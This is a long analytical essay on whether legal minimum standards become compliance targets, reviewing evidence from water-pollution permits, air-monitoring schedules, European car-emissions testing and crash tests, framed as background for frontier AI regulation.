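# Do Regulatory Minimum Standards Become Compliance Targets? The Evidence from Industry and Its Bearing on Frontier AI

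## What it means for a legal minimum to become the target

A minimum standard is the lowest level of safety or quality that the law allows. It may limit what a factory discharges, or set the least capital a bank must hold or the fewest hours of nursing a care home must provide. Such a minimum is also called a floor, and critics often object that the floor becomes the ceiling, meaning that firms do only what the rule requires and officials then treat compliance as proof of safety. The same objection applies to laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. Those laws are too new to have much of a record, so most of the evidence has to come from other industries.

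### Four claims in one phrase

"The floor becomes the ceiling" covers at least four different claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

Clustering means that regulated firms gather at or just above the minimum. A good set of measurements from a single date can establish this. Levelling down means that firms that were above the minimum fall towards it because it exists. To show that the minimum caused the fall, researchers need a record of where the firms stood before the rule and an estimate of where they would have gone without it.

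Firms serve the measure when they put their effort into what officials test or record and neglect the purpose behind the rule. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, gives an example in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017). American regulators required containers for medicines and hazardous household products to pass a test of child resistance. Manufacturers complied, but adults also struggled with the new containers, and many people who got an aspirin bottle open left it open, which raised the risk of poisoning a child. Regulators took years to add a test of whether adults could open the containers. Detecting this kind of failure requires measuring the goal (poisonings) as well as the test result.

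The last claim, conformity taken as proof, is that a regulator, court, buyer or firm believes that meeting the rule shows the thing is safe. Bevan and Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) explains why this inference is weak. It studies the English health service in the early 2000s, when the government gave hospitals and ambulance services published "star ratings" based on targets, and managers who missed them could lose their jobs. These were targets for public bodies, not legal minimums for firms, but the same reasoning applies. An official who sees only a reported figure that meets the target cannot tell which of four cases lies behind it. The service may be good all round. It may be good where officials measure and bad where they don't. The figures may be accurate while the conduct behind them defeats the target's purpose, which Bevan and Hood call "hitting the target and missing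 the point". Or the organisation may have missed the target and doctored the data.

Bird and Park (2017) argue in *Turning Corporate Compliance into Competitive Advantage* that a pass-or-fail rule encourages managers to meet the standard "without further reflection" on its purpose. Scholars of regulation call this habit ritualism.

### Five firms and one minimum

Suppose an industry has five firms of equal size, with safety levels of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the law sets a minimum of 4. The two firms below the minimum have to improve, but the objection depends on what the two firms above it do. The table also shows accidents, assuming that each extra point of safety halves them and that a firm at level 6 has one a year.

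| | Safety levels | Mean | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4.0 | 31 |
| Only the laggards move | 4, 4, 4, 5, 6 | 4.6 | 15 |
| The leaders also drop | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 20 |

Firms cluster at 4 in both of the lower rows. In one, the rule raised the average. In the other, it left no overall gain, although the worst firm still rose from 2 to 4. Clustering alone, however tight, therefore doesn't show whether an industry improved. An inspector who arrives after the rule and finds firms at 4, 4, 4, 5 and 6 may be looking at an industry that started at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and improved. The same scores would appear if the firms had started at 4, 5, 6, 5 and 6 and two of them had slackened, lowering the mean from 5.2 to 4.6.

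The accident column also suggests that the mean may be the wrong measure to watch. When every firm ends at 4, the mean is unchanged but accidents fall by about a third, because the worst firms were causing most of them. This result assumes that the firms are of equal size. Levelling down is most dangerous where the safest firm is also the biggest. If the leader at level 6 does ten times the business of each of the others, accidents across the industry rise from 40 before the rule to 56 once every firm is at 4.

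### What economic theory predicts

Governments usually justify minimum standards on the grounds that buyers cannot see quality before they pay. In 1979 the economist Hayne Leland showed that quality generally tends to deteriorate when sellers know how good a product is and buyers do not, because sellers of better products have trouble charging more for them. He found that a legal minimum helps in a number of cases, though it is not generally the ideal remedy. He also found that an industry that writes its own minimum will probably set it too high, contrary to what most critics of self-regulation would expect. Metzger, who reworked the analysis for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that quality tends to deteriorate but found that a minimum may or may not be worth having.

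A richer account comes from Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, the working-paper version of an article of 1983. Buyers in this model judge a seller by what it sold last time. A seller with a good name can therefore cheat: it cuts quality to the legal minimum, collects the high price once more and leaves the market. Honest selling has to pay at least as well as that. Write c(q) for the cost of making quality q, q₀ for the legal minimum, p(q) for the price and r for the interest rate per period. Cheating earns p(q) − c(q₀) once. Honesty earns p(q) − c(q) in every period, which is worth (1 + r)/r times as much today. The price has to be high enough to make honesty the better choice, and competition from new sellers stops it from going any higher, so that

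p(q) = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)].

The second term is the premium that buyers pay for quality they cannot check. It depends on how much more the good product costs to make than the worst legal one. If the good product costs 10, the worst legal one costs 4 and r is 0.1, the premium is 0.6. If the minimum rises until the worst legal product costs 7, the premium halves to 0.3.

If buyers discover quality slowly or only some of the time, the effect is the same as a higher r, and Shapiro mentions safety features as something buyers may fail to detect even after purchase. If buyers learn a product's quality in only one period out of ten, the effective r is ten times larger, and the same change in the law cuts the premium from 6 to 3. A minimum therefore makes high quality cheaper and brings back some buyers whom the premium had driven away. Buyers who wanted the cheap goods that are now illegal lose,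 as do established sellers, whose reputations are worth less than before.

Shapiro's sellers are too small to influence one another. In a market with a few large firms, the high-quality firms may respond when a standard forces the others to improve. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) models firms that compete on both quality and price, and finds that the high-quality firms improve too, the reverse of levelling down. The standard makes the low-quality firms' products closer substitutes for theirs, which intensifies price competition. The high-quality firms then raise their own quality to widen the gap again, even though they already met the standard. They cannot restore the whole gap, so prices adjusted for quality fall and every consumer gains. Ronnen notes that the argument for a minimum is even stronger for safety products, because other people also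 benefit when someone buys a safer one.

Fairly small changes to the assumptions reverse the result. Garella (2003), in *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards*, assumes that buyers care about brand or design as well as quality. One of two competing firms, the leader, can improve its product more cheaply than its rival. Quality is a fixed cost spread over sales, so the leader's most profitable level of quality now rises and falls with its market share. When the law forces the rival to improve, the leader loses some customers, and investing in quality becomes less profitable.

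An example calculated from Garella's formulas assumes a brand-loyalty parameter of one third and that quality costs the weaker firm twice what it costs the leader. With no minimum, the leader chooses a quality level of 0.44 and the weaker firm chooses 0.11. With a minimum of 0.20, the weaker firm rises to 0.20 and the leader falls to 0.40. The simple average of the two firms' levels rises, but the average weighted by units sold falls slightly, from 0.333 to 0.320, because customers move to the weaker firm.

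Garella also looked at minimums that every firm already exceeds. These can still affect firms' behavior if buyers are unsure about quality. In one example, the minimum reassures buyers that a newcomer's product cannot be very bad, so the newcomer gains customers and the established leader puts less effort into quality. In another, where buyers are equally unsure about both firms, such a minimum can lead both to improve.

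*Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000) models firms that compete on quantity instead of price, and finds that even a mild minimum makes society worse off. *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 1998) finds that a minimum leads both leader and laggard to improve, but that a leader who commits to a quality level before the regulator acts can induce the regulator to set a weaker standard. If this happens in practice, a firm well above the minimum may be one reason the minimum is low.

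Theory does not settle the matter, because credible models support both levelling down and its opposite. Which model applies depends on facts about each industry, such as how firms compete and what buyers can observe.

### How researchers test the claims

One way to tell whether anyone is responding to a legal line is to plot firms, or readings, by their distance from it. If nobody is, the plot should pass smoothly through the line. A pile just on the permitted side and a dip just beyond it show that somebody is. English ambulance services, for example, had a target of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. A plot of response times should tail off raggedly past eight minutes, and for some services it did. For others it spiked at eight minutes and then dropped sharply. An official inquiry that Bevan and Hood cite found that a third of the services had "corrected"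 their times. The spike was evidence of clerks changing records, but it could easily have been mistaken for evidence of faster driving. A pile at the line shows that the line matters, but not whether the firms in the pile came from above or below, or whether they moved at all.

To learn the direction of change, researchers compare firms before and after regulation, and they also need an unregulated group for comparison. The law-review article *Building Better Compliance* illustrates why with American air quality, which has improved greatly over fifty years of regulation. Over the same period, much polluting industry moved abroad for cheaper labour, so some of the improvement would have happened without regulation. A comparison group is meant to remove the effect of such changes. Researchers subtract the change among unregulated firms from the change among regulated ones.

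Bevan and Hood could compare England with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which did not adopt star ratings. By March 2003, almost no patients in England were reported as waiting more than twelve months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. This large effect is evidence against the view that targets achieve nothing.

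The design assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the rule, which nobody can check directly. Its results can also mislead if the measure is faulty. The National Audit Office found that nine English health trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. A comparison of waiting times alone would have counted one hospital as a success because it met its target for new eye patients. It did so by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count towards the target, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

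The best way to check a measure that may have been gamed is to compare it with one the regulated party does not control. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to check air monitoring under the US Clean Air Act, where some monitors sample only once every six days, on a schedule that polluters and city governments can look up. Air quality was significantly worse on days when the monitors were off. The gap came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city was at high risk of breaching the standard. Patient surveys provided a similar check in England. Hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients in 2004/05 had been through the department within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed recalled being through that quickly.

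This is about as direct as evidence for serving the measure gets. It cannot establish levelling down, because it doesn't show whether the air on unwatched days was worse than it would have been without a standard. Such evidence also requires an independent instrument, which many industries lack.

Accident inquiries are the richest source of evidence on what people believed, and therefore on whether they took conformity as proof of safety. Investigators read internal documents and question the engineers, managers and inspectors involved. But these inquiries happen only after disasters. If a hundred plants all do the bare legal minimum and one explodes, investigators will correctly report that it did the bare minimum, and readers will conclude that minimum compliance causes explosions. Nobody will have investigated the other ninety-nine, which did the same. Readers cannot tell how much the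 behaviour contributed without knowing how common it was among plants that stayed safe.

*Building Better Compliance* notes that investigations of major industrial accidents commonly find that owners and operators had broken basic safety rules. A firm that broke these rules fell below the legal minimum rather than stopping at it, so its accident is better evidence about enforcement than about minimum standards.

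### Three types of rule

How the law states the minimum affects what firms can cluster at and what researchers can measure. A prescriptive rule says what a firm must do or install, such as a particular filter on a chimney. A performance standard sets a result, such as a limit on emissions, and leaves the method to the firm. Management-based regulation, as Coglianese and Lazer describe it in *Management-Based Regulation*, directs a firm to do its own planning towards a public goal. The firm has latitude in how to reach that goal, and its planning usually produces documents that the regulator can examine.

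Performance standards are the best regarded of the three types because they let firms find the cheapest way to meet the goal. They also give firms the most reason to aim at the compliance test itself. Coglianese observes in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017) that the case for them remains largely theoretical and that researchers have produced little evidence on how they work. They do at least supply a number, which lets an outsider see who is above the minimum and by how much. Management-based rules often supply none. A firm can do the minimum by writing a thin plan or by writing a detailed one and ignoring it, and someone has to read the plan and inspect the plant to find out which.

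## Pollution permits: factories that discharge less than they may

American water pollution permits limit what each plant may discharge, and the discharge records are some of the strongest evidence against the claim that firms do no more than the minimum. In 2001 the Patuxent Water Reclamation Facility, a sewage works in southern Maryland, had a permit that allowed 20 to 30 milligrams of a common pollutant per litre of wastewater, depending on the season. Its wastewater contained about 8 milligrams per litre. Many other large American plants also stay far below their limits, and economists have debated why since the 1990s.

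### How a permit works

Under the Clean Water Act, a plant that discharges directly into a river or other body of water needs a permit. As Earnhart and Friesen (2014) explain in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, the permit sets a limit for each pollutant that depends partly on the condition of the local water, so two factories in the same industry can face different limits. Each plant measures its own discharges and reports them, generally every month, to the regulator, which is usually a state agency. Inspectors visit occasionally, but the regulator can impose a penalty based on the plant's own report. Employees who falsify reports risk prison. The permit also requires a general type of water treatment but otherwise leaves the method to the plant, so it is mainly a performance standard.

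Most of the research covers two pollutants. Biochemical oxygen demand (BOD) measures how much oxygen the waste will take from the water as it decays. Total suspended solids (TSS) are particles carried in the water. Researchers divide a plant's discharge by its limit, so a ratio of 0.4 means the plant discharges 40 per cent of what its permit allows, and a ratio above 1 is a violation.

### How far below the limit plants stay

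Shimshack and Ward's *Enforcement and over-compliance* (2008) cites an earlier finding by McClelland and Horowitz that pulp and paper mills together discharged about half the BOD that their permits allowed. Shimshack and Ward's own data cover 251 large mills in 28 states between 1990 and 2004. On average, these mills discharged 38 per cent of the BOD and 31 per cent of the TSS that their permits allowed, and in a typical month only about 1 per cent were in violation.

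Other plants, like mills, also discharge less than their permits allow. In a paper for a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) workshop, published as *Beyond Compliance* (2001), Sushenjit Bandyopadhyay and John Horowitz examined about 2,500 plants from 1992 to 1999. Nearly nine in ten were sewage works. The average ratio of actual to permitted biochemical oxygen demand (BOD) was 0.40.

Loose limits do not seem to explain why factories discharge less than they may. If the limits were too loose to matter, cleaning the water a little more should cost almost nothing, but McClelland and Horowitz estimated that removing one more ton of BOD cost pulp and paper mills $13,000 in 1992. Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz doubted that the cause was treatment equipment coming only in large sizes, which would force a plant to either break its limit or beat it by a wide margin. Most plants' records showed gradual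 improvement, and few showed the sudden drop in discharges that a big new installation would cause.

The plants could also be lying about their discharges. Shimshack and Ward compared mills' reported discharges with and without recent inspections in which officials took their own samples, and found no sign of misreporting. That is reassuring, but weaker evidence than independent measurements would be.

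The finding of widespread overcompliance is for BOD and TSS, the pollutants that regulators have traditionally concentrated on. Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz did not find the same pattern in a preliminary look at other pollutants, although they had too few readings for a proper analysis. Plants may be far below the limit mainly for the pollutants that regulators watch most closely.

### The safety margin

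No plant can control its discharges exactly. The microbes that digest the waste respond to temperature, acidity and light, and many treatment basins are outdoors. A plant that aimed for an average of 30 mg/l under a limit of 30 mg/l would exceed the limit about half the time.

Suppose that its monthly readings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 mg/l, and that its managers will accept a 1 per cent chance of a violation in any month. In a normal distribution, one reading in a hundred lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The plant must therefore aim for a mean of

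30 − (2.33 × 5) ≈ 18.4 mg/l,

which is 61 per cent of the limit. Even this is not especially cautious. Over five years of monthly reports, if each month is independent of the last, the plant has a 45 per cent chance of at least one violation. The table shows what happens when managers want less risk or the discharges are more erratic.

| Standard deviation (mg/l) | Accepted risk of violation | Mean to aim for (mg/l) | Share of the limit |
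|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% a month | 18.4 | 61% |
| 5 | 0.5% a month | 17.1 | 57% |
| 5 | 1% over five years | 12.1 | 40% |
| 7.5 | 1% a month | 12.6 | 42% |

The last row is close to what Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz found. In their data a plant's standard deviation averaged about a quarter of its limit, or 7.5 mg/l for a limit of 30, and the average plant discharged 40 per cent of what it was allowed. Some of this agreement is luck, because real readings have a long upper tail and some of the variation came from changes in equipment. But a safety margin alone could plausibly explain the typical gap.

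A plant that keeps its average discharge a fixed margin below the limit still sets that average by the limit. If the regulator lowers the limit by 5 mg/l, the plant lowers its average by the same amount. Yet a search for readings clustered at the limit would find nothing. Average discharges far below the limit are good evidence against clustering, but they don't show that managers care about anything except staying legal.

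If safety margins explain the gap, plants with more erratic discharges should keep lower averages. Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz tested this on sewage works, grouping them by limit and adjusting for size. They measured variability by the standard deviation of the logarithm of monthly discharges. Among the 952 plants with a limit of 30 mg/l, an increase of 0.1 in that measure was associated with a typical discharge about 9 per cent lower. Among plants with a limit of 45 mg/l, it was about 5 per cent lower. They found no relationship among plants with a limit of 20 mg/l and could not explain why.

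These effects are smaller than the theory implies. If discharges follow the lognormal distribution that EPA assumes, a plant that held its monthly risk at 1 per cent would cut its typical discharge by about 21 per cent in response to the same increase. Variability and size together accounted for only 9 per cent of the differences among the plants with a limit of 30. Errors in measuring variability would weaken the measured relationship, but something besides the safety margin probably helps explain why the cleanest plants discharge less than the rest.

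### What a fine does to plants that comply

Shimshack and Ward found that in the year after a state fined a mill for excessive discharges, the other mills in that state cut their own discharges by about 7 per cent on average. Even mills well within their limits responded, which a simple view of enforcement would not predict. There were only 39 fines in the whole sample, and half were for $9,000 or less.

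Average discharges could fall merely because the worst mills had stopped breaking the law, so Shimshack and Ward also estimated the effect of fines at several points in the distribution of discharges. Discharges fell at every point they examined, from the cleanest quarter of readings to the dirtiest tenth. Nine in ten BOD readings were below about 75 per cent of the limit, so most of the reduction was in discharges that were already legal. When they reassigned the fines to mills at random, the effect disappeared.

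Compliant mills have reason to worry, because about half of all BOD violations came from mills whose typical discharge was less than half the limit. A fine on a neighbour suggests that the regulator has become stricter, which makes a wider margin worth paying for. In the example above, managers who cut the risk they will accept from 1 to 0.5 per cent a month lower their average discharge from 18.4 to 17.1 mg/l, also a fall of about 7 per cent.

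The mills' behaviour fits this account. After a fine, BOD fell most at mills where an accidental BOD violation was most likely. TSS also fell most at these mills, apparently because the same treatment removes both pollutants. Shimshack and Ward conclude that ordinary economic incentives, rather than altruism, explain changes in the margin. They do not try to explain why it is so wide in the first place.

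Chemical plants responded differently. Earnhart and Friesen studied 406 large plants between 1996 and 2001 and examined the frequency and size of federal penalties separately. On average, the plants discharged about 32 per cent of their limits for total suspended solids. Where penalties on other plants in the state were small, more frequent penalties were followed by higher discharges. This increase was statistically significant in about 70 per cent of the monthly observations, while more frequent penalties significantly reduced discharges in only 10 per cent. Larger penalties on other plants never significantly raised discharges, and they reduced them in 31 per cent of observations. When penalties were both frequent and large, increasing either their frequency or their size reduced discharges.

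Earnhart and Friesen suggest that managers may comply partly because they think it right, and that a weak threat undermines this motive without creating much fear of punishment. Managers may also believe that the "storm has passed" once the regulator has penalised someone else. The data cannot separate these explanations. The result is somewhat fragile, because it appeared with only one of the researchers' three measures of enforcement. They had good reasons to prefer that measure, but the other two showed no effect.

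### Neighbours and the licence to operate

Managers often give a different reason for staying below the limit. *Social License and Environment Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2002) covers 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand and draws on about 70 interviews with managers, regulators, activists and others. The mills discharged on average 37 per cent of the BOD and TSS that their permits allowed. Many managers spoke of a "social license", meaning that a mill can operate only while its community and the wider public tolerate it. One said, "We have to continuously convince the public we have a right to exist." At another mill, managers feared bad publicity from a violation more than the legal penalty.

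Gunningham and colleagues argue that this pressure works in two ways. It makes the consequences of a violation worse, so mills widen their safety margin, as a driver might stay a little below the speed limit on a well-policed road. It also leads some mills to spend money on improvements that an ordinary profit calculation would not justify, to build a reputation they may need after a spill. Only in the second case are mills clearly aiming at something other than the legal limit.

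The interviews cannot show how much each kind contributes, because the researchers had no meaningful way to measure the strength of social pressure and managers have an interest in describing themselves as good neighbours. Law and community pressure were also hard to separate. One American manager said environmental groups did more than EPA to hold companies to account, partly because they could sue. *Shades of Green*, a book about fourteen pulp mills in the same four countries, concludes that steadily tightening standards were crucial to improvement and that social pressure helps explain why some mills went further than others.

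Statistical evidence on local pressure is mixed. Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz reported that sewage works in richer communities discharged less relative to their limits, even after allowing for variability. Most of these works were publicly owned, so they had no need to win customers with a green image. Earnhart and Friesen found no joint effect from six features of the local community, including income and unemployment. But they compared each plant with itself over about six years, and communities change slowly, so they could easily have missed a real effect. Small firms seem to feel less of this pressure. *Unexplored aspects of the social licence for SMEs*, based on interviews at 110 small and medium-sized manufacturers, finds that the pressure was generally weak and that traditional regulation remained essential.

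Some firms exceed a rule's requirements so that the rule no longer applies to them. Mark Sharfman, a management researcher, told the EPA workshop about 16 natural gas wells where the oil company Conoco spent $560,000 on equipment to capture escaping vapour. The equipment saved $60,000 worth of gas a year. It also saved more than $2 million in compliance costs, because the wells now emitted so little that they no longer needed air permits.

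Overcompliance can also consist of extra paperwork, which does not in itself reduce pollution. At the same workshop, Leisha DeHart-Davis and Barry Bozeman presented a survey of more than 500 companies applying for air permits. Companies that hired consultants spent more on their applications, which the researchers took as a sign that these companies were doing more than the law required.

### The air on unwatched days

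All the water figures come from the plants' own reports. For air pollution, Zou's satellite readings provide an independent check on monitors that sample only every sixth day. The readings covered 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013. Weather and traffic do not follow a six-day cycle, so a regular dip in pollution every sixth day is hard to explain except as a response to the monitoring.

Pollution was on average 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7 per cent after a month in which a county's fine-particle pollution had exceeded the level of the annual standard, but there was no detectable gap when pollution was far below the standard.

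Zou found no such gap around monitors that ran every day, or around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the same schedule but measured hazardous pollutants with no legal standard to enforce. When officials retired a six-day monitor, the gap closed because pollution rose on the days the monitor would have run and hardly changed on the others. The gap had therefore come from cuts on monitored days. Similarly, when carmakers gamed emissions tests, their cars' emissions were unusually low only under observation.

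The clearest evidence about who was responsible concerns local governments. EPA uses the monitors to judge whole counties, not individual factories, and a county that fails can lose federal highway money and face stricter rules for its industry. When they expect bad air, many local agencies issue "Action Day" warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. Zou found that agencies were about 10 per cent more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day. The difference is only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so warnings cannot be the whole explanation.

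Firms probably contributed too, but the evidence is indirect. Large gaps were more common in counties with many makers of wood products, which use only about 60 per cent of their capacity and can easily shift production by a day. Zou thought it unlikely that factories had organised the cuts among themselves, because many polluters would have had to cooperate and factories rarely have ready access to the previous month's readings. Local officials do have those readings and may have coordinated the cuts, but Zou did not observe any official asking a factory to cut back.

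More frequent monitoring seems to remove most of the problem. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was less than 0.3 per cent and could have been due to chance. According to EPA figures from 1993, a site cost about $21,000 a year with sampling every sixth day and $41,000 with daily sampling.

A monitor can also miss a bad day because someone has switched it off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether more than 1,300 monitors tended to shut down when local governments issued air-quality alerts based on their own forecasts. They found clusters of suspiciously timed shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas.

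## Vehicle emissions and crash tests: cars built for the test

Air monitors sample the air that people breathe, but a new car's official emissions are measured in a laboratory, where a driver takes the car through a fixed routine on rollers. In Europe, once the law began to depend on official carbon dioxide (CO₂) figures, they fell much faster than emissions on the road, partly because carmakers lowered their test results with methods that the rules did not forbid. American carmakers also designed cars to do well in a crash test, but those cars became safer in real crashes.

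### How a driving cycle produces a number

Until 2017 the European test was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). As Reynaert and Sallee explain in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2019), a professional driver followed a set series of speeds and accelerations on a treadmill for cars, and technicians used the captured exhaust to calculate how much fuel the car burned. A separate coasting test measured how much the air slowed the car down. The fixed routine made cars comparable, but it also meant manufacturers knew exactly which kinds of driving would count.

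The test result became a legal target only later. The EU announced a CO₂ standard in 2007 and began to enforce it in 2012. The standard limits the average official emissions of all the cars a company sells, so a company can still sell high-emission models if it sells enough low-emission ones. No carmaker met the standard when the EU announced it. If carmakers had left their cars unchanged, they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. Several countries also began to tax cars according to the same official emissions figure.

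Carmakers could lower the test figure by building more efficient cars or by preparing the test car to score well. They removed optional equipment to save weight, taped over the seams in the bodywork, took off the side mirrors and overinflated the tyres. The rules did not expressly forbid any of this, and carmakers paid the firms that ran the tests. American law was much more explicit about the test car and the procedure.

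### The gap between test and road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has for years tracked the resulting gap, the percentage by which a car's emissions on the road exceed its official emissions. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, put the average gap at 4 per cent for cars registered in 2001 and about 37 per cent for those registered in 2016. Between 2009 and 2020, the official emissions of the average new car fell by 26 per cent, but its estimated emissions on the road fell by only 12 per cent.

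Reynaert and Sallee measured the gap independently, using fuel cards that Dutch employers gave to drivers of company cars. Drivers entered their mileage each time they filled up, which produced usable records of 24 million fill-ups by 266,000 drivers. The gap stayed between 12 and 20 per cent for models released up to 2006, but was almost 55 per cent for 2014 models. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65 per cent of the improvement in laboratory results after the policy began was false.

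Company-car drivers may well drive wastefully, but that would explain a rising gap only if they had become more wasteful over time. If people drove less carefully when their cars used less fuel, the gap should have been larger and grown faster for diesels, which are more efficient, but this did not happen. Allowing for the age of the cars reduced the estimated rise from 41 to 34 percentage points. The main weakness is that there is no unregulated comparison group, because the standard applied to every carmaker and they all knew about it years ahead. Still, the timing strongly suggests that the policy caused the rise, and the gap grew at all ten brands with the most data.

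This is good evidence that carmakers designed cars to do well on the test, but not of levelling down. Average fuel consumption on the road still fell, from 6.5 litres per 100 kilometres for 2008 models to 5.9 for 2014 models.

### Who gains when carmakers game the test

Reynaert and Sallee found that car buyers can benefit overall when carmakers game emissions tests, even though they pay for more fuel than they expected. A carmaker that cuts its average emissions honestly may have to use prices to steer customers towards cars they like less. Gaming the test avoids that cost, and buyers share the saving.

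They simulated this for the Dutch market of 2007, assuming that a standard required a 5 per cent cut in fuel consumption, carmakers met it entirely by gaming, and buyers believed the official figures. Choosing the wrong car cost buyers about €17 per household, but they gained €232 from the effect on prices. The environment was worse off than under honest compliance, because average fuel consumption was 6.3 per cent higher and people bought 4.6 per cent more cars. Without any standard, the same amount of gaming left buyers €24 per household worse off.

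The result depends on how expensive honest compliance would be. In the simulation where fuel-saving technology cost less than buyers were willing to pay for it, gaming cost them €375 per household. But if compliance is expensive, buyers have little financial reason to demand an honest test. The simulations also suggest that a standard roughly triples what a single firm gains by gaming while its rivals stay honest.

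### Volkswagen and the line between optimising and cheating

In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned on the full pollution controls only during tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

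Such software is legally a defeat device, and both the United States and the EU ban it. Volkswagen's cars were therefore illegal, so the case shows little about whether law-abiding companies stop at the minimum. The same is true of the companies that manipulated fire tests on products later used at Grenfell Tower in London. The Volkswagen case is better evidence that regulators can treat passing a test as proof of low emissions on the road. They approved the cars for years based on laboratory results, until researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, drove some of them on ordinary roads with portable instruments.

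Overinflating the tyres can make a result just as unrepresentative as software that detects the test, but the two differ in law and in how easily a regulator can stop them. If the rules set no tyre pressure, the regulator can see the loophole and close it. A car that detects the test will defeat a better test too, as long as it can still recognise one. Volkswagen's cars polluted less during tests, much as cities in Zou's study had cleaner air on monitored days, but Volkswagen also hid its method from the people approving its cars.

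Some engine settings that improve test results also help on the road, but only in conditions like those of the test. Engineers may tune an engine to burn little fuel at the speeds used in the test, which also benefits anyone who drives at those speeds. Many European diesels also reduced their pollution controls outside a certain temperature range. Carmakers said this protected the engine, and EU law has an exception for that. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a software update that Volkswagen had supplied to replace its original cheating software. The update kept one of the pollution controls fully effective only between 15 and 33°C. The court held that it was a defeat device, and that the exception could not cover one that operated for most of the year.

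### The 2017 reforms

In September 2017 the EU began to replace the NEDC with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which has a longer and faster driving cycle and tighter rules for preparing the car. The EU also began to require road tests for nitrogen oxides, although cars could at first emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. Since 2021 new cars have had to carry meters that record fuel use. National authorities must now check official CO₂ values on cars already in use, according to a European Commission report.

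The new test was much more realistic. Among cars registered in 2018, the average gap was 30 per cent for those with NEDC figures and about 8 per cent for those with WLTP figures, based on fuel use that German drivers logged on a website. In the same data, the WLTP gap had grown to about 12 per cent by 2023. The on-board meters show a larger gap, of 18 per cent for cars registered in 2021 and 19 per cent for those registered in 2023. The two sources probably differ largely because the website covers mainly private cars, so comparing the website's 8 per cent with the meters' 19 per cent would exaggerate the growth.

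The change of test also gave carmakers a reason to report high emissions for a time, because the EU had defined its later targets as percentage cuts from a starting value under the new test. The campaign group Transport & Environment warned in *Ending the cheating and collusion* that raising the laboratory results by 10 grams per kilometre would wipe out more than half of the fuel savings expected from the law by 2025.

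### Plug-in hybrids

The largest remaining gap comes from a formula. A plug-in hybrid can run on a battery charged from the mains or on its engine, so its official emissions depend on how far regulators assume people drive on the battery. In simplified form,

official CO₂ = U × (CO₂ on battery) + (1 − U) × (CO₂ on engine),

where U is the assumed share of distance driven mainly on the battery. Suppose a car emits 160 g/km on its engine and nothing on its battery. If U is 85 per cent, its official figure is 24 g/km. If its owner actually drives only 25 per cent of the distance on the battery, it emits 120 g/km, five times as much.

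The official data show a gap of about this size. The European Commission's first report on the meter readings covered 600,000 cars of all kinds and found that plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official CO₂, according to Auto Express. Díaz and colleagues found, in later official data on about 8 million cars, that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 265 per cent more than their official values and those registered in 2023 emitted 401 per cent more. The 2023 figure is less certain because the data covered only 16 per cent of that year's plug-in hybrids, against 54 per cent for 2021.

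This gap can arise without anyone tampering with a test. The formula counts a larger share of driving as electric for cars with a longer electric range, so a carmaker can lower the official figure by fitting a bigger battery, whether or not owners charge it. Between 2018 and 2023, the average official emissions of new cars fell by 28 per cent, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that emissions on the road fell by 15 per cent. Nearly all of the real reduction came from fully electric cars. Among all other new cars, official emissions fell by 16 per cent and real emissions by 1 per cent.

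The EU corrected the formula in 2025 and is due to correct it again in 2027, but newmobility.news (2026) reported in June that a draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections. Oeko-Institut's *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions of plug-in hybrid vehicles* (2026), a study of about a million cars, warns against weakening the planned changes. The newest official data, published by the European Environment Agency (2026) in September, cover only cars registered by 2024, so they cannot show whether the 2025 correction worked. EU law also requires the Commission to assess by the end of 2026 whether it could use the meter readings to adjust each carmaker's CO₂ results from 2030. Such an adjustment would reduce what carmakers gain from low laboratory figures that drivers cannot match.

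### One side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is an American nonprofit funded by car insurers. It rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor, and gives awards to the best. No law requires a car to do well in its tests, but carmakers compete for high ratings.

In 2012 IIHS introduced the small-overlap test, in which only the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. The impact misses most of the structure designed to absorb a crash, so the test is harder than the federal government's head-on test. At first, only about 10 per cent of the vehicles tested earned a good rating. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

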